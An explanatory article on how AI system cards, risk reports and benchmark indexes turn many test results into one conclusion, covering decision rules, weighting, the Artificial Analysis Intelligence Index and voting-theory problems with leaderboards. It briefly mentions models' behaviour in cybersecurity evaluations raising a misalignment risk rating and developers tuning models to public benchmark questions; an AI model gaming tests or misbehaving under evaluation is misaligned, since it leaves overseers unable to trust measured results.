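# Justifying which evaluation criteria are decisive in AI capability and safety reports

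## How many test results become one conclusion

Companies that develop AI models, and organisations that compare them, publish reports on what the models can do and how safe they are. A report may contain dozens of measured results, called indicators (benchmark scores, expert ratings, trial outcomes), but end in a single conclusion, such as a place in a ranking, a level of risk or a decision to release. The authors use a decision rule to get from the indicators to the conclusion, but they may not state it. Different rules can lead to different conclusions from the same indicators, so a reader can check every number and still not know how the authors reached theirs.

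### The documents and their evidence

The most common of these documents is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a "model card" or "model report". A few developers also publish risk reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the card covers one model at its release, while a risk report covers all of the company's models at a given date, the threats they might pose and the measures against those threats. An index combines several indicators into a single number, called an aggregate score, and usually ranks models, companies or countries by it.

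Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, are common in these reports because a developer can run them on every model and compare the scores. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model on a harmful project and record how much it helps; Anthropic's biology and chemistry experts rated the help they received on a scale from 0 to 4. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes an uplift study as a comparison between people who have the model and people who have only existing tools such as internet search, often with random assignment. Developers also use assessments by outside organisations and incidents, meaning things a model did in testing or in use that nobody had set out to measure. Incidents alone can change a conclusion. For example, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low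 after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, whereas traditional risk management combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Policies usually describe that level in words, and no single test measures it. Developers therefore set indicative thresholds, which are scores on particular tests that count as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached the capability threshold. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help in breaking into a company's network. The developer might set the indicative threshold at 80% on a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 85%, it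 has passed the indicative threshold, but someone still has to judge what a novice could do with it.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which scores 158 benchmarks, makes resistance to saturation one of its three components. A high score on a saturated test still shows that a model can do at least what the tasks demand, but not how much more it could do. In one of Anthropic's tests, on running covert influence campaigns, the score fell in the range the company associates with a threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people.

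### Five decision rules

The most familiar rule is the weighted average. The author multiplies each indicator by a weight, based on how much it should count, and adds up the products. A reassuring result can then offset an alarming one, and the weights determine by how much. The average doesn't show how the results vary, so five middling results can give the same average as a mixture of extremes.

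Another rule marks each indicator as a pass or a fail and bases the conclusion on the number of passes. A very high score counts the same as a narrow pass, so a strong result on one test can make up for at most one failure on another. The count doesn't show how far each score was from its threshold, or whether two of the passes come from tests of the same skill.

Some conclusions follow as soon as any one result reaches its cutoff. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives a cybersecurity example, in which a model meets the company's "Critical" threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. Reassuring results elsewhere can't offset the one that triggers the conclusion. However, this rule treats a model that falls just short of every cutoff the same as one that falls far short of them all. Adding tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm,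 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23%.

When the worst result decides, the authors grade every indicator on a common scale and adopt the most serious grade as the overall one. This method also prevents good results from offsetting bad ones, but it gives a graded answer, so a result below the most serious grade possible can still raise the conclusion. The other indicators have no influence, and any flaw in the worst-scoring test directly affects the conclusion.

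The last rule is overall expert judgement, in which people read all the evidence and decide. Any result may offset any other, by an amount nobody has fixed beforehand. Its great advantage is that experts can allow for a saturated benchmark, a badly designed task or an unforeseen incident. The disadvantage is that outsiders have no calculation to repeat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that Anthropic's risk ratings are, at the margin, "a function of vibes", though he thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good.

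A report can also combine averaging with minimum scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which scores how far AI developers let affected people shape their systems. The index averages four groups of indicators with equal weights. For buyers and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends adding a minimum score in each group, which limits how much a high score in one group can make up for a low one in another.

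### One set of results, five conclusions

To illustrate the differences, consider a hypothetical case in which a developer wants to rate a model's danger as Very low (below 20), Low (20 to 39), Moderate (40 to 59), High (60 to 79) or Critical (80 and above). The developer has five indicators, all converted to a scale on which 100 is the most dangerous, and each has its own threshold.

| Indicator | Score | Threshold |
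|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | 94 | 70 |
| Expert red teaming | 62 | 60 |
| Outside assessment | 44 | 50 |
| Review of incidents | 36 | 50 |
| Uplift trial | 14 | 40 |

Under the counting rule, the developer assigns Very low to fewer than two passed thresholds, Low to two, Moderate to three, High to four and Critical to five. Under the rule that any single result suffices, one passed threshold means High.

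| Decision rule | Working | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, equal weights | 250 ÷ 5 = 50 | Moderate |
| Count of thresholds passed | Two of five | Low |
| Any single result suffices | At least one passed | High |
| Worst result decides | 94 | Critical |
| Overall expert judgement | Panel trusts the trial and discounts the benchmark as saturated | Very low |

The developer could publish the first table in full and then defend any of the five ratings.

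### Testing whether an indicator is decisive

An indicator is decisive if a plausibly different result on it would have changed the conclusion. A reader can check this by removing the indicator, moving its threshold or changing its weight, and then working out the conclusion again. Each change must be one that an informed person could argue for without special pleading.

Under the equal-weight average, removing the knowledge benchmark lowers the score from 50 to 39, and the rating falls to Low. Removing any other indicator leaves the average between 47 and 59, still Moderate, so the uplift trial does not appear decisive by this check. But if the trial carried half the total weight and the other four indicators shared the rest equally, the average would be 36.5 and the rating Low. Whether the trial is decisive therefore depends on whether half the weight is a defensible share for the only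 indicator that measures what people can do with the model, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

The counting rule is more sensitive to where the thresholds are set. Raising the red-teaming threshold from 60 to 65 would leave one pass and a rating of Very low, while lowering the outside assessment's threshold to 40 would add a third pass and make the rating Moderate. An indicator that stayed below its threshold can therefore affect the rating as much as one that passed. Under the worst-result rule, only the benchmark matters, and without it the rating drops from Critical to High. If the expert panel is right that the benchmark is saturated, the most severe of the five ratings depends on the least informative test.

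When any single result is enough for a High rating, and both a benchmark and red teaming meet the bar, removing either one leaves the rating unchanged. Neither is decisive alone, but removing both would lower the rating. A careful reader therefore tries changing results in pairs as well as one at a time.

When a conclusion rests on expert judgement, the reader cannot test which results were decisive, because only the panel knows what would have changed its mind. The panel can address this by stating a falsification condition, meaning the results that would have led it to a different conclusion. It could say, for instance, that a trial score above 40 would have meant High. Mowshowitz similarly asks Anthropic what sort of higher number would have triggered the next threshold in biology. Anthropic does consider decisiveness when it plans its testing. It may skip uplift trials for some models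 that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

### Guidance from composite indicators

Statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, mostly for indexes that rank countries. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Three of its steps are directly relevant to AI reports.

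Normalisation puts indicators with different units on one scale. A common method, min-max, computes (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum), so the lowest performer gets 0 and the highest gets 1. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks models this way, taking the minimum and maximum from the models it tested. If all models score between 96% and 98% on a nearly saturated benchmark and between 20% and 80% on another, min-max makes the two-point gap count as much as the sixty-point one. The OECD warns about this effect, and also warns that a single extreme value can distort the scale for the other scores.

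According to the handbook, weights are value judgements whatever method produces them. This applies to equal weights too. If an author averages ten coding tests and two safety tests equally, coding makes up five sixths of the score. Giving each group half the weight, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* does with general and specialised benchmarks, removes that imbalance but makes each safety test count five times as much as each coding test. Correlated tests raise a related problem, because two tests of the same skill count it twice. *Benchmark Health Index* derives its weights statistically, from how much its three components vary and how far they diverge from one another, and arrives at 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%. The calculation is objective, but someone still has to decide that variation and divergence should determine the weights.

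The type of average also matters. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. In an index where high scores are good, this is cautious because it penalises a serious weakness. In the invented case, where high scores mean danger, it is lenient because the one reassuring trial lowers the result to about 42, compared with 50 for an ordinary average.

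Sensitivity analysis systematically tests which choices behind an index are decisive. The analyst varies those choices, recomputes the ranking many times and records which ones change it. The OECD handbook does this for the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combined eight indicators of countries' technological capacity. The Netherlands, originally ranked sixth, came anywhere from 6th to 16th depending on the combination of weights and aggregation method. Leaving out one indicator, receipts from royalties and licence fees, worsened its rank under every aggregation method.

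To measure how much each choice X contributed to the uncertainty, the analysts computed its share V(E(Y | X)) ÷ V(Y), where Y is the average shift in countries' ranks, E is an average over all the other choices and V is the variance. The share is large when fixing X alone would remove much of the uncertainty. The aggregation method had a share of 0.245, leaving out an indicator 0.148 and the weighting scheme only 0.038. Including interactions with other choices raised the share for weighting to 0.327. The single-choice shares added up to about half, so the rest of the variance came from choices acting together, like the two thresholds in the invented case that mattered only as a pair.

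Other indexes are more robust, at least to the variations tested. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries and the European Union on their preparedness for artificial sentience, shifted its two largest weights by five percentage points and also tried equal weights. Under equal weights, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.995, and one jurisdiction changed tier. This was a fairly mild test because the original weights were already close to equal. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) tests a wider range of variations, with five methods of normalisation, two kinds of average and several ranking methods from voting theory. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends publishing scores and ranks with confidence intervals, so that readers can see how much the results depend on such choices.

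### Result, rule and reason

A report that discloses its test results may still omit the rule that combines them into a conclusion, or the reasons for that rule. In the invented case, "uplift trial: 14" is a result, and "We average five indicators equally and call 40 or more Moderate" is a rule. To justify the rule, the report would have to explain why a trial with human participants should count no more than a quiz, and why Moderate starts at 40 rather than 35.

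OpenAI's either-or condition for "Critical" is a disclosed rule that an outsider can check a model against. Justifying the rule also requires an argument about the harm each ability could do, to show why either alone should be enough. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) read the first version of Anthropic's safety policy as a measurement model, a procedure that infers something unobservable, here catastrophic risk, from things people can observe, such as test scores and red-teaming results. The policy's numerical thresholds were public and readers could apply them, but one of the six problems she listed was that specific thresholds lacked rigorous justification.

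Equal weighting often goes unjustified too. The OECD cautions that equal weights, though easy to state and seemingly neutral, may disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for them. A justification does not have to prove that the weights are correct. The OECD's handbook accepts that there is no objective way to set weights, but it does not reject composite indicators for that reason, provided their makers state their aims at the outset, keep the whole process open, and test whether the chosen method serves those aims.

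## A weighted capability index: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, combines nine tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. The score is a weighted average, and the company publishes all the weights. Readers can therefore work out how much each test contributed to a model's rank, and whether other reasonable weights would have changed that rank.

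### The components of version 5

Version 5.0 of the index came out in October 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded the physics test and renumbered the index 5.0.1, but did not change the weights. Four groups each make up 25% of the index, and individual components count for 5% to 15%.

| Group | Component | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects spread over several simulated weeks | 15% |
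| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
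| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not inventing answers to the same questions | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions from many academic fields | 10% |

Raschka (2026) lists the same weights in his online gallery of model architectures and recalculates the group scores from the published test results. For Mistral Large 4, he gets 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general group. These average 26.05, compared with the official score of 26.0.

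The weights apply to whole tests, so a single task can count for far more in one test than in another. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and a weight of 10%, so each question is worth 0.01 points on the index. The hard subset of CritPt has the same weight but only 40 physics problems, so each problem is worth 0.25 points, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

Language models do at least some of the grading on tests that carry 60% of the index's weight. A version of OpenAI's GPT Luna is the grader for three quarters of that share, so one company's model helps to score its competitors' models. This leaves little room for favouritism on HLE-Diamond, where the grader compares each answer with a known correct one. There is more room for it on FrontierCode, where the grader judges code against a list of criteria. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from three companies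 to reduce this bias.

### The reasons for the weights

Artificial Analysis has explained the direction of its changes better than the exact weights. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1, which shifted weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long piece of work using software tools, and removed IFBench, which had become saturated. Announcing version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it wanted tests closer to real work, and more private tests to make the index harder for developers to game. Tests with private questions or answers carried 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and, as Artificial Analysis announced later in September, 45% in version 4.3. Their share in version 5 is 60%, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

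These are good reasons for including a test, or for giving it more weight than before. They don't explain why AA-Briefcase counts three times as much as AutomationBench-AA, when both are private, agentic and modelled on office work. They also don't explain the weights of the four groups. In January 2026, each group had 25%. By June, agentic tasks had 34%, coding and science 24% each, and general ability 18%. In September, agentic tasks and general ability had 30% each, and coding and science 20% each. In October, all four had 25% again. Artificial Analysis doesn't justify the equal split where it lists the weights, an omission the OECD's handbook warns about.

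The October change was also bigger than it looks, because Artificial Analysis moved tests between groups at the same time. GDP.pdf went from General to Knowledge Work, the new name for the agentic group. HLE-Diamond joined General, although its predecessor, Humanity's Last Exam, had counted as science. Sorting the tests of version 4.3 into the groups of version 5 gives weights of 40% for knowledge work, 20% for coding, 10% for science and 30% for the general group. By that measure, knowledge work lost 15 percentage points and science gained 15. Applying the older proportions to Raschka's group scores for Mistral Large 4 would give 30.8 instead of 26.0 for the same test results.

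Artificial Analysis justifies the weights in its separate indexes of professional ability more specifically. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the real tasks of a field, based on a taxonomy of work activities like that of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index, but only 5% of the legal one. This argument is open to dispute, since a mistake may do the most harm in a rare task. But someone who knows the profession can at least compare the weights with how people in it spend their time.

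### How scaling changes a weight

The gap between two models on the index is a sum over the components:

gap = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here w is a component's weight, and a and b are the two models' scores on it. A component's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the difference in scores. Anything that stretches or compresses the scores changes that effect, even if the stated weight stays the same.

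The clearest case is AA-Briefcase, which produces an Elo rating, like those used in chess, instead of a percentage. Judges compare submissions in pairs, and a statistical model combines the results with pass rates on a list of criteria to calculate the rating. To put this rating on the same scale as the other tests, Artificial Analysis computes (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An extra 100 Elo points adds 0.05, or five points out of 100, which at a weight of 15% adds 0.75 points to the index.

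In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model's rating at 1720, 146 points above Claude Fable 5. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that lead wins about 70% of games. The lead would add 1.1 points on the index with the present conversion. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead of 2000, it would add 2.2 points, and AA-Briefcase would in effect have twice its published weight. The 500 doesn't affect the gap, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Artificial Analysis says it may change the conversion as models improve, to keep them distinguishable.

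Scoring rules can have a similar effect. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. If one model meets 95% of the criteria and another meets 90%, and their errors are independent, they would pass about 51% and 25% of the tasks. The five-point difference in criteria met becomes a 26-point difference in tasks passed, and its contribution to the index rises from 0.25 to 1.3 points.

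A test on which all the leading models score alike has almost no influence, whatever its nominal weight. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the top three results in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. The test had a weight of 6% in version 4.1, so the gap between first and third would be worth 0.06 points. Even at a weight of 20%, it would be worth only 0.2. Min-max normalisation would have magnified these differences, but the Intelligence Index uses the percentages as they are, so a saturated test loses influence even though its nominal weight stays the same. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from version 4.2 for this reason.

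Replacing a saturated test with a harder one lets that part of the index distinguish between models again. In July, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the test did not separate them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 scored 49.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%. Because the test has a weight of 10%, this difference gives Opus 5 a 0.9-point advantage on the index. Artificial Analysis also changed the software the models work through, so the harder tasks may not account for the whole difference.

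CritPt kept its 10% weight in version 5 but lost 30 of its 70 problems, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. For two models that can both solve those 30, a difference of four problems was 5.7 percentage points on the full set and is 10 on the remaining hard subset of 40. With the same published weight, that difference now adds 1.75 times as much to the gap between their index scores.

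### Whether other weights would change the order

If one model scores higher than another on every component, no set of weights can reverse their order. The weights can affect the order of the leading models on version 5 because, as IT之家 points out, none of them came first on all nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

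Reweighting may still not change the ranking when the overall gap is wide. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives that model 57 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scored 63% and Kimi 34%, which accounts for 4.4 of the 11 points between them. Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67% to Astra's 59.1%, which narrows the gap by 0.8 points. Increasing the weight of that test alone, and shrinking the others in proportion, would put Kimi ahead only if the test made up more than 60% of the index, a weight hardly anyone would defend in a measure of general ability.

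The choice of weights matters more when two models have close scores. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, whose coding group consisted of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, a scientific programming test, at 10% each. Astra led by 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench, while Fable 5.1 did better on SciCode. Terminal-Bench had counted for 16% in version 4.1. Restoring that weight and cutting SciCode to 4% would keep the coding group at 20%, but Astra would gain at least 0.4 points on Fable 5.1.

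Another defensible change would favour Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf to 5% in version 5. If it had done so in version 4.3 and moved the other 5% to AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5.1 was ahead, Fable 5.1 would have gained about 0.35 points or more on Astra, which had led GDP.pdf by 33.2% to 26.2% in version 4.2. Artificial Analysis rounds the overall scores, so a tie can hide a difference of nearly a point, and either change would break the tie only if its effect were larger than that hidden difference. Artificial Analysis has itself used the changed weights for GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench, which it set at 16% in version 4.1. The weights of 4% for SciCode and 20% for AA-Briefcase are further from its practice, since it gave SciCode 8% in version 4.1 and has kept AA-Briefcase at 15%.

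The actual revisions had a larger effect, because they replaced tests as well as changing weights. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on version 4.2 and level with it on version 4.3. On version 5, Fable 5.1 scores 50 at its best setting, seven points behind Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1*). Artificial Analysis had dropped SciCode, where Fable 5.1 was stronger, and GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which Astra did worse than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It had added Terminal-Bench-Science, which Astra leads. Each of these decisions may have been right, but someone who consulted the index in early September and again in November would have found the order of the two models reversed.

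A new version of the index can also change conclusions about whole classes of models. On version 4.3, according to IT之家, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best open-weight models already available were 26 points behind. IT之家 takes the wider gap as evidence that developers had tuned their models to public questions. That may be part of the reason, but harder tests can also separate models that scored similarly on easier ones. Artificial Analysis made the tests both harder and more private in the same revision, so the wider gap fits either explanation.

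### The Epoch Capabilities Index

With version 5, Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. Its design draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both indexes are meant for comparing models over time. A weighted average does this badly because it requires every model to take the same tests, and nearly all the early models would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's models.

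Ho and colleagues describe the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The researchers observe only the scores and choose the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. A model that does well where most others fail gets a high C, even if nobody ran it on the easier benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets both by assigning values to two reference models.

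The formula in this method implies weights, though no one sets them by hand. As capability rises, the expected score s changes at a rate of α × s × (1 − s), which is 0.25α at a score of 50% and about 0.04α at 96%. A benchmark on which a model scores close to zero or to the maximum therefore provides little information about the model's capability and has little effect on the estimate.

The choice of benchmarks still matters, however. If half of them test mathematics, C will be skewed towards mathematical ability. The formula also gives each model a single capability, so it treats a model that is excellent at programming and poor at law as a middling one with large errors. It also assumes that a good enough model would score 100% on any benchmark. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index report (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of MMLU Math to 42%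 of GSM8K. On a test with many faulty questions, a perfect model might score well below 100%, and the method would then underestimate it. Anthropic fits its own version of Epoch's index and has to make the same kinds of choices.

Jo and Wilson, in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025), argue that even an ordinary accuracy figure depends on assumptions like these. They treat evaluation as inference, in which a researcher starts with a theory of what an ability is and derives a way to estimate it. Their example is models whose answers change when someone slightly rewords a question. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on average across several wordings, but only 60% correctly in every wording. Which figure describes its ability depends on whether ability means typical or reliable success. Jo and Wilson's methods estimate ability along with the uncertainty from rewording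 and from the limited number of questions.

AutomationBench-AA shows how large such a difference can be. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% if partly completed workflows earn partial credit, and 41.6% if only fully completed ones count. Both figures come from the same runs, and in both cases breaking one of the task's safety rules forfeits all credit. Artificial Analysis uses the first figure in the index, but a company that wants to run the model unattended would probably care more about the second.

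### Whether the tests measure what they claim

Weights can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean et al., 2025), a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how well benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, which psychologists call construct validity. In the review, 29 experts assessed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They found recurring problems in how researchers define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers' recommendations include defining what a benchmark should measure before building it.

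Their sample came from academic conferences, so it provides little evidence about the private and commercial tests that now dominate the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis has addressed part of the problem by choosing tasks that resemble paid work. AA-Briefcase gives a model spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. Such tasks make it more plausible that a high score reflects useful ability, but a simulated office still leaves out colleagues, changing instructions and the consequences of mistakes.

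Epoch AI tested the connection directly in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the key findings.

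The difference could have two explanations. Each model may be better on some of the benchmarks, so that their strengths cancel out in the total, while the organisation's work needs what one of them is good at. Different weights would then bring the index closer to the result. Alternatively, the benchmarks may barely test the skills involved, such as noticing which finding is important, and then no weights would help. Either way, the organisation would have been wrong to treat the two models as interchangeable because they tied.

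### A total and its parts

There is still a good case for a single number, because few people can keep ten component scores in mind for dozens of models. Anyone choosing or writing about a model will form an overall impression anyway, and a published formula is easier to criticise than an impression. Artificial Analysis calls its index a "helpful synthesis" for comparing models, and accepts that it may not suit every use. Raschka treats it as a broad check on a new release. A single score also makes it easy to compare ability with price. For example, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

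The index is less useful for following a trend. On its release in September, Fable 5.1 scored 66, the highest score Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured by then. After two revisions of the index, its score was 53, and on version 5 it is 50. The model did not get worse, so scores from different versions of the index cannot be plotted on the same graph. Raschka therefore records the date and version with each score, and Artificial Analysis offers the Progress Index for comparing models over longer periods.

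Critics of a single number usually argue that group scores should appear next to it. A company could learn from Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 that the model is far behind the leaders, but not that it scores three times as high in knowledge work as in science. With the four group scores, a reader can also apply other weights and check whether two models stay in the same order, a question that voting theorists have studied in more general form. The scores for individual tests would allow a stricter check, and Artificial Analysis publishes them on each model's page, but they are harder to take in at a glance and many readers never open that page. Raschka fits the total and the four group scores into two lines.

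## Benchmark leaderboards: how the method of combining scores changes the ranking

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their results on several tasks. A weighted average is one way to combine those results. Others are to average each model's rank across tasks or to count how often it beats the other models. Voting theorists have compared such rules since the eighteenth century, and AI researchers apply their findings by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate.

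### Three rules, three winners

Suppose three invented models take three tasks.

| Model | Coding | Law | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65.0 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 78 | 66.0 |

Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it scores higher on more of the tasks. A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and law, and C beats A on law and mathematics. These results form a cycle, so the rule gives no winner. Average rank produces a three-way tie, because each model comes first once, second once and third once. A has the highest mean, but only because of its 30-point lead on coding. If A had scored 65 on coding, it would still have won that task, but its mean would have dropped to 65 and C would have had the highest mean.

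Cycles also occur in real data, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues show in *Beyond Arrow* (2026). They used results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from Stanford CRFM's testing framework, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The voters here are three measures of performance on one subject rather than three tasks, but the cycle arises in the same way.

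With more tasks, the three rules can each name a different winner.

| Model | Tasks 1 to 4, each | Tasks 5 and 6, each | Task 7 | Mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 60 | 40 | 64.0 | 1.86 |
| B | 71 | 62 | 50 | 65.4 | 1.71 |
| C | 70 | 61 | 90 | 70.3 | 2.43 |

A wins by pairwise majority because it beats each rival on four of the seven tasks. B has the best average rank because it never comes last. C has the highest mean because of its score on task 7. All three answers are valid, but someone who needs the work in task 7 should choose C. Someone who will mostly do the first four tasks might as well choose A, though its advantage there is tiny.

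### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. For benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that use only the order of the models on each task, when there are at least three models and two tasks. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- It works for every possible pattern of results.
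- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on any third model.
- No single task always determines the overall order.

Pairwise majority breaks the condition that a ranking must not contain cycles, and average rank breaks the condition that a third model must not change the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average place for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

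The theorem does not cover the mean, which depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. When models are ranked by their mean score, adding a model can't change the order of two others. However, ten points on a law test then count the same as ten points on a coding test, and a report that uses the mean has to justify that equal weighting.

Arrow's theorem shows that every order-based rule fails for some pattern of results, but leaderboards can still be meaningful because that pattern may never occur in practice. Problems arise only when models rank in a different order on different tasks. Zhang and Hardt made this point for benchmarks in 2024 with a version of the theorem. According to *Metritocracy* (2025), their version involves a trade-off between diversity and sensitivity: the more the rankings vary across tasks, the more easily an irrelevant change can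 affect the overall order.

### When majority comparison is consistent

*Beyond Arrow* drops the condition that a rule must work for every possible pattern, and examines which patterns are safe for pairwise majority. It considers three patterns, the first two of which require an odd number of measures.

A set of rankings is single-peaked if someone can arrange the models in a line so that, on every measure, results get steadily worse on either side of that measure's best model. For example, on MMLU's questions about human ageing, a newer GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and an older GPT-4 was the briefest. Putting the older GPT-4 between the other two produces such a line. The older GPT-4 also beats each of the others on two of the three measures, so it is the clear winner even though each measure has a different leader.

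Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models contains a group that each measure ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than the others. The strictest pattern is near-agreement, in which any two measures rank all but at most one pair of models in the same order.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the patterns held for all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held for all subjects in 40.9% of the combinations, group separability in 34.7% and near-agreement in 13.2%. Majority comparison often works even without these patterns. It gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

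The result is less reassuring when the measures involve real trade-offs. Single-peakedness held throughout in 99% of combinations when all the measures were versions of accuracy, but these versions differ mainly in how much extra text they allow around a correct answer. It held throughout in 33% of combinations when the measures included speed or brevity. Most of the sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, although majority comparison gave a consistent ranking on 40 and a clear winner on another 21.

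### Experiments in reordering

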